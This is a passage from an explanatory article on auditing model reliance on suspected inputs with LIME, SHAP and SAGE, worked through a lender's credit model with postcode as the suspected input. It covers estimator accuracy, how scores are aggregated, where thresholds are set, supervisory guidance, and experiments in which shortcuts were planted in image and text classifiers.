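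Two refinements give more accurate scores from the same number of rows. One is to avoid drawing the same row twice. The other, paired sampling, adds the opposite of every sampled row, with the ones and zeros swapped. Pairing helps because errors in the linear formula can cancel, as they do in the loan model. The row with only P switched on gives 0.3 and its opposite, with I and H on, gives 0.7. The linear formula above gives 0.4 and 0.8. Both are too high by 0.1, so their difference, −0.4, is correct. The differences for the other two pairs are also correct, and the three differences, together with the fixed total of 0.6, determine all three scores.

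*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved this in general. Any v is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a row and its opposite, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and the even part drops out of a regression on paired rows. In experiments in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), pairing reduced the squared error of the paper's own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more.

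### Exact scores for linear models and trees

When an auditor can see inside the model, sampling the rows may be unnecessary. In a linear model each input has the same effect whatever the others are, so the order of switching doesn't matter. For interventional SHAP, the score of an input with coefficient w is

φ = w · (x − mean of x in the reference data)

and φ₀ is the average prediction over the reference data. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives φ₀ as the model's intercept, but the scores then add up to the prediction only in special cases, for instance when every input has a mean of zero.)

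This formula can give a small score to an input that the model relies on entirely. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman, with reference data in which 90% of the applicants are men. For a male applicant, gender scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For a woman, it scores −0.9. The model uses only gender in both cases, but an auditor who checked only men would see a small score. A second version of the model recommends only men who are good at lifting. For a man who is good at lifting, gender scores 0.05 and lifting 0.45, although the model's rule treats the two inputs the same way. Lifting scores higher because many of the reference applicants are men who are not good at lifting and very few are women. An auditor should therefore also check the scores of people with the rarer value of a suspected input.

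A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Joint effects occur only among inputs tested on the way to the same leaf. When SHAP mixes an applicant's values with a reference case's, only those inputs affect whether the mixed case reaches that leaf. Tree SHAP divides each leaf's value among those few inputs, then adds up the results over all the leaves and trees, which linearity permits. If reaching a leaf requires a steady income and a favoured postcode, and the applicant has both but the reference case has neither, each of those two inputs gets half of the leaf's value.

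The original algorithm takes time proportional to T·L·D² for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 100 trees of depth 4 with 16 leaves each, that is roughly 26,000 steps, regardless of the number of inputs. The algorithm has two variants, which can disagree when inputs are correlated. One uses reference data that the auditor chooses. The other, called path-dependent, uses the number of training cases that went each way at each test in the tree, so the auditor cannot choose the reference.

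Most of the recent work on trees is about speed:

- Linear TreeSHAP reduces the time per tree to the order of L·D, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains, though *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) warns that it is numerically unstable.
- *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) deals with large reference sets. Explaining n cases against m reference cases used to take time proportional to n·m, and its algorithm needs only n + m. For 1,000 of each, that is 2,000 units of work instead of a million.
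- *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was faster on a graphics processor than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests. When it used a cheaper approximation, its scores changed by at most 4 parts in 100 trillion.

For tree models, computing time is no longer a good reason to explain only a handful of cases. For other models, some auditors train trees to imitate the original model and run Tree SHAP on those trees. The scores are exact for the imitation, but it may rely on the suspected input less than the original does.

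### How accurate are the estimates?

For a black box with many inputs, the scores remain estimates, and joint effects among the inputs are the main factor in how hard they are to estimate. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if v has no joint effects, the sampled regression gives exact scores once it has enough distinct rows to determine them.

Kernel SHAP was in wide use for years before anyone proved how many rows it needs. Musco and Witter proved a guarantee for a modified version, Leverage SHAP, which chooses the number of ones in a row uniformly at random and then picks a row of that size. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large sets of inputs more often. For n inputs and a fixed chance of failure, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n·log n + n/ε evaluations of v to achieve

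sum of squared errors ≤ ε · γ · (sum of squared true scores)

The number γ compares the part of the model's answers that an additive formula fails to fit with the part it fits, so joint effects increase it. In tests on a model of the Adult census data, with ten evaluations per input, the SHAP package's Kernel SHAP had an average squared error equal to 1.0% of the sum of squared scores, and Leverage SHAP had an error of 0.4%. Plain Kernel SHAP, without the two refinements, had an error of 6%.

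These errors are small for the scores as a whole, but an auditor is usually interested in a single score, and often not the largest. Suppose the true loan scores were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the estimates had a squared error of 1% by this measure. The postcode's score could then be wrong by as much as 0.035, about a third of its true value, even though the estimates still added up to 0.6.

Guarantees for Kernel SHAP itself followed in 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that, for n inputs, a sample on the order of n·log⁴ n is enough for the usual large-sample description of its error to hold, against n·log² n for Leverage SHAP. Worst-case bounds can be too loose to be of much use. *Adalina* (2026) gives one with explicit constants for a variant called unbiased Kernel SHAP. For a model with 20 inputs and outputs between 0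 and 1, the bound requires about 700,000 evaluations to keep the combined error of the scores below 0.05 with 95% confidence, while exact scores would take 1,048,576. The bound becomes useful only with many more inputs, since it grows roughly in proportion to n while the number of evaluations needed for exact scores doubles with every added input.

Fumagalli and colleagues benchmarked 11 estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 inputs, allowing about 100 evaluations per input. Their own method, OddSHAP, had the best average rank. It fits a set of boosted trees to the sampled evaluations to identify large joint effects, then includes the odd ones in the regression. On crime data with 101 inputs, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 36 for unbiased Kernel SHAP, the variant with the explicit guarantee. OddSHAP's advantage depends on a large sample, and on the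 smallest models it did no better than RegressionMSR, which also starts with a simpler stand-in for v. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes RegressionMSR as computing the stand-in's Shapley values, then using sampling to correct for the stand-in's errors. Without a correction, a stand-in of the wrong form can leave an error that no number of evaluations removes.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds joint effects directly to Kernel SHAP's regression, which requires a lot of computation when there are many of them. *ShapleyOG* (2026) focuses on the odd part and chooses queries adaptively. In its tests on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, the errors of different estimators using 4,096 evaluations each differed by a factor of at least 40. Readers can therefore tell little about accuracy from the number of evaluations unless the report also names the estimator.

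All of these results take v as given. In practice v is itself an average over a sample of reference cases, which adds a second error that better regression can't remove. Because a score is a mean of single-reference scores, Merrick and Taly could attach an ordinary 95% confidence interval to it:

mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the single-reference scores) / √N

where N is the number of reference cases. They tried this on a model that had predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. With 100 random reference cases, the hour of the day scored −10, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set it shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. The SHAP package's Kernel SHAP warned users who supplied more than 100 reference cases, which in this example would have steered them toward the unreliable answer.

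A common way to reduce the computation is to summarize the reference data by a few cluster centers, found with the k-means method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated, because the scores now compare the case with the cluster centers instead of with the people in the training data. Sampling more rows makes these scores more precise but no closer to the scores for the original reference data.

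## How are the scores turned into a test of the whole model?

To test a suspicion about a whole model with LIME or SHAP, an auditor scores many cases, reduces the scores to a few numbers, and compares those numbers with a limit. Every step involves choices that can change the result, and there are so many that an auditor who looks at the scores first can often find a combination that gives the answer they hoped for. The auditor should therefore settle the choices before seeing the scores and report them with the result.

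### What to settle before computing any scores

An auditor should first name the suspected inputs and the standard for judging the model's reliance on them, since what the scores need to measure depends on that standard. If a leaked patient ID must not affect the output, the scores should measure each input's contribution to the output, as LIME and SHAP scores normally do. If the concern is that the model will lose accuracy when an input fails, the scores should measure each input's contribution to accuracy, which requires a different method.

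A suspected input may also take up several columns. If a lender stores postcode as 50 yes-or-no columns, each may have a tiny average score and none may rank near the top, even if together they change the model's output for many applicants. The auditor should add up the postcode columns' scores for each applicant before averaging over applicants. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution scores that includes how the study grouped its inputs, because scores for single columns are not comparable with scores for groups.

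The scores also depend on the reference data and the output scale. Depending on the reference data, the postcode's SHAP score for a single applicant can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability p or as its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch differences near 0 and 1. If we treat the lender's score as a probability of repayment, the favoured postcode raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 for some applicants and from 0.7 to 0.9 for others. Both gains are 0.2 in probability, but in log-odds the gain from 0.6 to 0.8 is 0.98 and the gain from 0.7 to 0.9 is 1.35.

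The scale can also change a ranking. When SHAP compares the applicant who has all three advantages, (1,1,1), to one who has none, postcode and payment history tie at 0.1 each in probability. In log-odds, postcode gets 0.61 and payment history 0.56, so postcode ranks second, behind income. Neither scale is wrong, but if the standard is stated in probability points, the scores should be too.

The auditor also has to choose the cases. A random sample of the people the model will score is the natural choice, as long as it is large enough to include the groups that matter. An auditor needs 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and 299 for a group that makes up 1%. One member is hardly enough to describe a group, so it often makes sense to sample small groups more heavily and then correct for this in the overall average.

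### Ways to combine the scores

The most common summary is the mean absolute score:

mean absolute score of input j = (|φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|) / n

Here φᵢⱼ is the score of input j in case i, and n is the number of cases. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent scientific papers that use this formula, on subjects from drinking water to dementia.

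We can compare it with the alternatives by returning to the lender's mixed population, in which 60% of applicants have a steady income, half have a clean history and half live in the favoured postcode, all unrelated to one another. If this population supplies both the cases and the reference data, the postcode's SHAP score is ±0.08 for applicants with a steady income and ±0.03 for the rest, with the sign depending on where they live.

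| Way of combining | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 0.192 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Share of the total (rounded) | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| How often it has the largest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| How often it is in the top two | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Mean absolute score, steady income only | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mean absolute score, no steady income | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
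| Mean signed score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor could truthfully describe the postcode's role as 0.06, as a fifth of the total, as never the main factor, or as one of the top two factors for most applicants. The top-k figure depends heavily on the choice of k, and for postcode it rises from 0% to 60% when k goes from 1 to 2. The share has the advantage of being unit-free, but it depends on the other inputs. If the lender added a strong new predictor, the postcode's share would fall, even if moving house still changed every applicant's score by as much as before.

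Switching the postcode has an effect of 0.2 for applicants with a steady income and 0.12 on average over the population, and none of the numbers above matches either figure. The switch has no effect for applicants without a steady income, but they still get scores of 0.03 because SHAP's average includes orders in which the postcode is switched while the income still has a reference person's value, and 60% of the reference people have a steady income.

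Signed scores are useful when the auditor splits the cases by the suspected input itself. The postcode's mean signed score is +0.06 among people who live in the favoured postcode and −0.06 among everyone else. The gap of 0.12 equals the average effect of switching the postcode. The two are equal for any model if the inputs are unrelated and the cases come from the reference population, but they can differ if the inputs are correlated.

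LIME scores are harder to combine than SHAP scores. In tabular data, each LIME score applies to a range of input values, and that range changes from case to case, so an average combines scores that measure different things. The scores also don't add up to the prediction, so an input's "share of the total" has no clear meaning.

### What an average can hide

Suppose one input scores 0.40 for 5% of applicants and 0 for the rest, while a second input scores 0.05 for everyone. The first has a mean absolute score of 0.02, so it ranks below the second. If the 5% are all the applicants from one town, an auditor who uses only this ranking has probably missed the most important fact about the model, which is that it relies heavily on the first input for that town's applicants.

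Several simple additions would reveal it. The 99th percentile of the absolute scores is 0.40 for the first input and 0.05 for the second. The root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging and then takes the square root, gives large scores more weight and ranks the first input higher, at 0.089 against 0.05. A separate mean for each town would also show who the 5% are, but only if someone thought to split the data by town. A histogram of the suspected input's scores requires no further scoring, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the right group in advance.

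Signed averages can hide even more. An input that scores +0.1 in half the cases and −0.1 in the other half has a signed mean of zero. All three inputs have signed means of zero in the lender's population, as they would with any model when the inputs are unrelated and the cases come from the reference population. People who want a single number therefore take absolute values before averaging.

### Choosing a few explanations to read

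Instead of reducing everything to numbers, an auditor can read a small set of individual explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a method for choosing them, called submodular pick. It begins by running LIME on every case and storing the absolute scores in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per input. Each input gets a global importance

Iⱼ = √( W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ )

For a fixed set of cases, this ranks inputs in the same order as the mean absolute score, though the square root narrows the gaps. The method then looks for the B cases that together cover the most importance, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. A set's coverage is the sum of Iⱼ over all inputs with a nonzero score in at least one of its cases.

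Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the method adds one case at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is "submodular", meaning that the gain from adding a case never grows as the set gets larger, so this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In a small illustration with five documents and five words, two documents cover four of the words, and a document that only repeats words already covered adds nothing.

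Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online who were not machine-learning experts. They used the classifier for atheism and Christianity messages that relied on words like "Posting", and a second one trained on data from which they had removed many misleading words. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but clearly less accurate on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants compared six-word explanations for six documents. They identified the second classifier as the better one more often when submodular pick had chosen the documents than when the documents were chosen at random.

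In a second experiment, participants marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Participants removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick chose the documents, and 157 when the documents were chosen at random.

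These results suggest that the method is good for finding suspicious inputs that nobody had thought of. It is less suited to checking an input named in advance. An input that matters a great deal in only a few cases has a low Iⱼ, for the same reason that its mean score is low, and the method may never select the cases that show its effect. An auditor who already suspects a particular input can instead read the explanations in which that input has its largest scores. The method is also of little use for tables with few inputs. If LIME gives all three of the lender's inputs a nonzero score for some applicant, selecting that applicant alone gives full coverage.

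### SAGE, which divides up accuracy

A mean absolute score says nothing about whether an input makes the model more accurate, because neither LIME nor standard SHAP looks at the true outcomes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a method that does, called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It applies Shapley's rule once to the whole dataset, with accuracy as the joint gain:

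v(S) = expected loss of the average prediction − expected loss using only the inputs in S

The first term is the error of a model that gives everyone the same average prediction. The second is the model's error when SAGE gives it only the inputs in S and averages its output over possible values of the others. An input's SAGE score is its Shapley value in this game, and the scores add up to the model's total reduction in loss.

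Assume that the lender's scores equal the true probabilities of repayment and that loss is squared error. Predicting 0.59 for everyone then gives an expected loss of 0.242, and the full model gives 0.195. SAGE attributes 0.0396 of the 0.047 difference to income, 0.0048 to postcode and 0.0025 to payment history. Postcode's share is about 10%, half its share by mean absolute score.

Suppose again that a lottery had assigned people to postcodes, so postcode is unrelated to repayment. People with a steady income then repay at the same rate in both places, which is the average of the two rates the model predicts. The mean absolute SHAP score for postcode is still 0.06, because the model hasn't changed. Its SAGE score becomes −0.0048, because using postcode now only adds error. An auditor enforcing a ban on postcode needs the SHAP score, while the lender could see from the SAGE score that it would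 lose no accuracy by complying.

Covert and colleagues used this kind of drop to find corrupted data. They trained a model on records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and then altered one input in the test data, for instance by adding one to every month or by recording call length in seconds where the model expected minutes. The altered input's SAGE score was visibly different from its score on the unaltered data, so the faulty column was easy to identify.

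As defined, SAGE fills in missing inputs with values that fit the ones it keeps, so two inputs that determine each other always get the same score, even if the model uses only one of them. In an audit, a nonzero score under this definition therefore does not prove that the model uses an input. In practice, the algorithm draws replacement values independently of the inputs it keeps. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information each input carries.

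In principle, an auditor could get the same scores by running SHAP on the loss of each case and averaging the results, but Covert and colleagues found that this takes between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as SAGE. SAGE needs fewer because it doesn't explain individual cases precisely. It also estimates the uncertainty of each score as it runs, and can stop once the largest standard deviation falls below a set fraction of the scores' range, such as 1%.

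The evidence that SAGE's scores are better than those of simpler methods is less impressive. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand random sets of inputs per dataset and checked whether the total score of the inputs in a set predicted how well the retrained model did. On German credit data, the correlation was 0.957 both for SAGE and for permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much worse the model does. Scores from retraining without one input at a time reached only 0.26. On the other four datasets, SAGE's lead over permutation importance was at most 0.003. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP scores.

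### Zero on every real case

Scientists sometimes use mean absolute SHAP scores to decide which inputs they can ignore. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that ignoring an input is not safe even when its interventional SHAP score is exactly zero in every real case.

Their main counterexample has two inputs, and the real data lie on a ring. The model's output changes with both inputs around the ring, yet the first input's score is zero at every point on it. They found the model with a linear program. Because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs, they could require the scores to be zero on the ring while making the output differ as much as possible between two points with the same second input.

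They give smaller versions on grids too. The following one, made on the same plan, is easy to check by hand. Four kinds of cases occur in the data, equally often, and the brackets mark combinations that never occur:

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |
| x2 = 1 | 0.4 | (0.5) | 0.6 |
| x2 = 2 | (0.8) | 0.5 | (0.2) |

In the real cases, the output is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending only on x1. When x1 is 2 and x2 is 1, the output is 0.6. With the real data as the reference, the average output is 0.5. If x1 comes first, SHAP keeps x1 at 2 and draws x2 from the data, which gives an average of 0.4, so x1 gets −0.1. If x1 comes second, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so x1 gets +0.1. The two cancel, so x1's score is zero.

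The same thing happens in the other real cases. All the credit goes to x2, which gets +0.1 when the output is 0.6 and −0.1 when it is 0.4, although x2 has the same value in both cases. The outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 in the corners cause this, and no real case produces those outputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by shuffling each column of the data separately before running SHAP, and using the shuffled rows as both the cases and the reference data. Shuffling breaks the connections between inputs, so every combination in the grid now appears. x1 scores +0.2 or −0.2 in the corners, which contain a quarter of the shuffled rows, so its mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.05.

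They proved that if an input scores zero on every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on it anywhere among those combinations, which include all the real cases. For scores that are small but not zero, they proved a weaker result. If a model with d inputs has outputs between 0 and 1, and the input's mean absolute score on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the input satisfies

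mean squared difference from the model < d² · ε

A similar result, with an added term for the error from using a finite sample, holds for Kernel SHAP even if its estimates of the Shapley values are poor.

The bound is too loose to serve as a threshold. In the lender's population the inputs are already unrelated, so shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. The postcode's score of 0.06 gives a bound of 9 × 0.06 = 0.54, but the best formula without postcode has a mean squared difference of only 0.006. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only when the score ε is below 0.25/d². With 20 inputs, the score must be below about 0.0006.

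The guarantee for small scores applies to the average over shuffled rows. If real cases make up only a small part of those rows, the model could still depend on the input in real cases without raising the average much. The guarantee doesn't extend to large scores. A large score after shuffling may come entirely from combinations such as pregnant men, where the model's behavior affects nobody.

An engineered counterexample doesn't show how often trained models behave like the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their method to people who already use SHAP to discard inputs, and don't present it as the best way to do so. An auditor can easily run the test on shuffled data alongside the ordinary one, and a suspected input that scores near zero on real data but not on shuffled data deserves a closer look.

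### Setting the threshold

The papers collected by Bhattacharjee and colleagues use different cut-offs. One medical study reported the top 20 of 48 variables, and a study of wastewater treatment examined the top 4 of 32. A study of brain images and alcohol misuse counted an input as most significant if its mean absolute score was at least twice the average over all inputs.

Rules like these can be reasonable for choosing what to study next, but they are poor tests of over-reliance. The average of the lender's three mean absolute scores is 0.101, so the brain-imaging rule would require 0.201. Income scores 0.192 and would not count as significant, even though it accounts for most of what the model does. With 50 inputs, the same rule would pick out any input with 4% of the total. Whether the model is judged to over-rely on postcode should not depend on how many other inputs it has.

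Setting the limit in the units of the model's output avoids this. The lender might cap postcode's mean absolute score at 0.02 and its score for any one applicant at 0.05. For a leaked identifier, the limit is zero, with an allowance for sampling error. Testers should set any limit before they see the results.

If the limit is instead set as a number of reversed decisions, counting them requires changing the postcode and running the model again. Subtracting each applicant's postcode score from the prediction and counting the approvals that disappear can give the wrong answer. For example, with a cut-off of 0.8, the subtraction lowers the (1,1,1) applicant's prediction from 0.9 to 0.82, which is still an approval. If the same applicant lived elsewhere, the model would return 0.7 and the lender would refuse the loan.

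### Reporting the test

With these choices made, the lender's report could be quite short:

| What to report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the credit model now in use; probability of repayment |
| Suspected input | postcode, treated as one input |
| Cases | 1,000 recent applicants, chosen at random |
| Reference data | 1,000 other applicants from the same population |
| Method | exact interventional SHAP |
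| Ways of combining | mean absolute score; largest absolute score |
| Limits set beforehand | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Result | 0.06 and 0.08, so the model fails both |
| Known weakness | income receives part of the credit for the postcode bonus |

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers most of these entries. It also includes a sanity check, such as replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones and confirming that the scores change, and a measure of how faithful or stable the scores are. Their completed example is for a credit-risk model with 14 columns. In its last item, they warn that the scores may understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two have a correlation of 0.71.

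The checklist covers explanations of individual predictions and has no item for recording a limit or when the auditor set it. A report on a whole-model test should include both. Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

### What financial supervisors ask for

Under the European Central Bank's guide to the models banks use to calculate capital requirements (ECB, 2025), a bank should use a set of explanation tools if its machine-learning model has no straightforward relationship between inputs and outputs. The tools should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions and how much the key inputs contribute to each prediction. The bank should document the tools' weaknesses and check at least once a year that the tools are still appropriate. The guide's rules on explanation don't name a particular method or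 set a limit on any input's score.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss LIME and SHAP in *Managing explanations*. They reviewed guidance on model risk from five countries and found that little of it mentions explainability explicitly. American agencies have since replaced most of their 2011 guidance, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). For complex models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think one explanation method may not be informative enough, and they suggest that supervisors may need to require several. Their paper was published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but it gives their own views and is not binding.

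They also cite advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that would let insurers deploy complex models if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognize the tools' limits. One of the association's examples is a message telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. A customer would probably take this to mean location accounts for a fifth of the price. In the lender's model, postcode also has a 20% share by mean absolute score, but for an applicant with a steady income and a clean history, it determines whether the score is 0.7 or 0.9.

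Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations may not match the model's actual decision, that small changes in the data can alter them drastically, and that misleading ones can look plausible. They add that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. This is a serious problem for a test like the lender's. We know its scores understate the effect of switching the postcode because we can read the formula, which an auditor of a real black-box model can't do.

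## Do LIME and SHAP find reliance that was planted on purpose?

Experimenters can get around this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a misleading input to the training data, make sure that a model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method scores it highly. In tests from 2016 to 2022, LIME and SHAP usually gave an obvious shortcut more than its share of the score, but the results varied a lot with the kind of shortcut. There is much less evidence that explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Nearly all of these tests used text or images, so they are only indirect evidence about a lender's tabular data.

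### The tests in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough to read directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and let each model use at most ten words in any one review. LIME then listed ten words for each review, based on 15,000 altered versions of it. On average, the lists contained over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

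That hit rate doesn't count false alarms. If a model used only four words in a review, LIME could list all four, add six words that the model ignored, and still score 100%. The models tested also suited LIME, whose scores for text were later proved meaningful for linear models and simple trees.

Another test came closer to checking whether a model relies on specific inputs named in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues picked a quarter of the words at random and labeled them untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting all of those words from the review changed it. A simulated user, who knew which words were untrustworthy, had to judge whether the prediction was too, using only LIME's formula and subtracting those words' coefficients.

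For the lender's model, whether this succeeds depends on the cut-off. Removing the (1,1,1) applicant's postcode lowers the score from LIME's equal-weight formula from 0.85 to 0.75 and the model's score from 0.9 to 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.8, both changes turn an approval into a refusal, so the simulated user would be right to distrust the approval. With a cut-off of 0.72, the formula's score still passes but the model's does not, so the user would trust a decision that depends on the postcode.

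LIME did better in this test than three alternatives, for four kinds of model and both sets of reviews. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a method accepts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. However, two of the alternatives list words without showing how much each contributes, so the simulated user applied a cruder rule to them and rejected a prediction if its list contained even one bad word. This difference in rules may explain some of LIME's lead.

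In a third simulation, the user didn't know in advance which inputs a model relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so with equal classes its presence made one class twice as likely. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so it didn't help predict the class. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

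The simulated user read a few explanations from each forest, marked any artificial words in them as bad, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME and submodular pick than with the other methods. But this user recognized every artificial word immediately, which a real auditor can't count on doing.

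### What people noticed

In the newsgroup experiment, real people faced a similar choice. They had to tell the original classifier from the cleaned one, which did better on new web pages. With 100 people in each condition, participants were good at identifying the cleaned classifier whichever explanation method they saw, though they did better with LIME than with a greedy method that deletes words one at a time. The experiment therefore supports showing people word lists in general at least as much as it supports LIME.

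The misleading words were also easy to spot. When participants deleted words to improve the classifier, at least half of them agreed on 174 of about 200 deletions. It is harder to judge whether postcode belongs in a credit model than to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

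| | Before seeing LIME's explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small study, but we can't tell how much of it LIME caused. The students looked at the same ten photos twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The students also never saw explanations of a classifier without the planted flaw, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

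### Is the model really using the shortcut?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and 13 other methods on a neural network that tells birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture.

The experimenters knew where the shortcut was, so they could compare each method's map of scores with an ideal map that puts everything on the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. LIME's maps reached 0.59 and Kernel SHAP's 0.58, while the other methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.70. In a more lenient comparison, where the target was partly the method's own map of the bare background, LIME reached 0.88, the third-highest result, and Kernel SHAP reached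 0.78, the lowest. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can diagnose this kind of shortcut, but they set no threshold for counting a map as a detection, so the similarity scores can't be converted into hit rates.

They also asked 54 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The participants saw maps from three gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, rather than from LIME or SHAP. With two of the methods, the median rating was 2 for a classifier with a planted background and 4 for a sound one. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the faulty classifier.

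Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the ideal map used in the bird and dog test. They found that a model trained on that dataset can classify accurately from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both. A model can therefore learn the real signal even when a shortcut always gives the right answer, so a map that attributes part of the prediction to the bird may be correct.

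Their own design rules this out by weakening the real signal. They keep each image's original label with probability r and otherwise flip it, and only then add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images that now have the positive label. Without the artifact, no model can have an expected accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the picture itself doesn't help predict the label, so a model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³, so a model that accurate must be using the artifact.

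Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species. The artifacts were blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise and a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and a correct explanation of those would put almost all of the absolute score inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the score inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Randomly placed scores would put about 40% there. SHAP therefore picked up the artifacts, but it also put nearly a third of its score on parts of the image that could hardly have helped the network.

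The methods often detected reliance on a watermark more easily when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing, and a good explanation would then highlight the spot where it would have been. LIME can cover a watermark and measure how the model's output changes, but it cannot add one. This also matters for tables, where a blank field can be as informative as a filled one.

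SHAP also gave more of its score to watermarks in larger type, although the network depended just as much on small ones. Other methods and artifacts showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need help with the less visible artifacts.

They also worked out how much credit an artifact deserves when the picture keeps some of its information. Treat the altered region and the rest of the picture as two players, with accuracy as their joint gain. For a nearly perfect model, accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the region (whether or not the rest is available), and at most r with the rest alone. The region's Shapley value is then at least

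½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = 0.75 − r/2

The total gain is 0.5, so the region's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as this formula predicts. For the other artifacts, no method's scores followed this pattern, which Zhou and colleagues find concerning, especially for SHAP. But their calculation divides up accuracy, as SAGE does, while SHAP divides up a prediction, so the two can differ even when SHAP's scores are computed perfectly.

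They advise first training a separate model that has to use a known input, then checking whether the planned method highlights that input. A lender could assign repayment outcomes by coin flip, fill a spare column with a code that matches the outcome, train its usual kind of model, and run LIME or SHAP with its usual settings. Because the results depended so much on the artifact, the planted column should resemble the input the lender is worried about. A stand-in for postcode, for example, would need many different values and some correlation with income, though correlated inputs cause further problems.

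### When nobody has named a suspect

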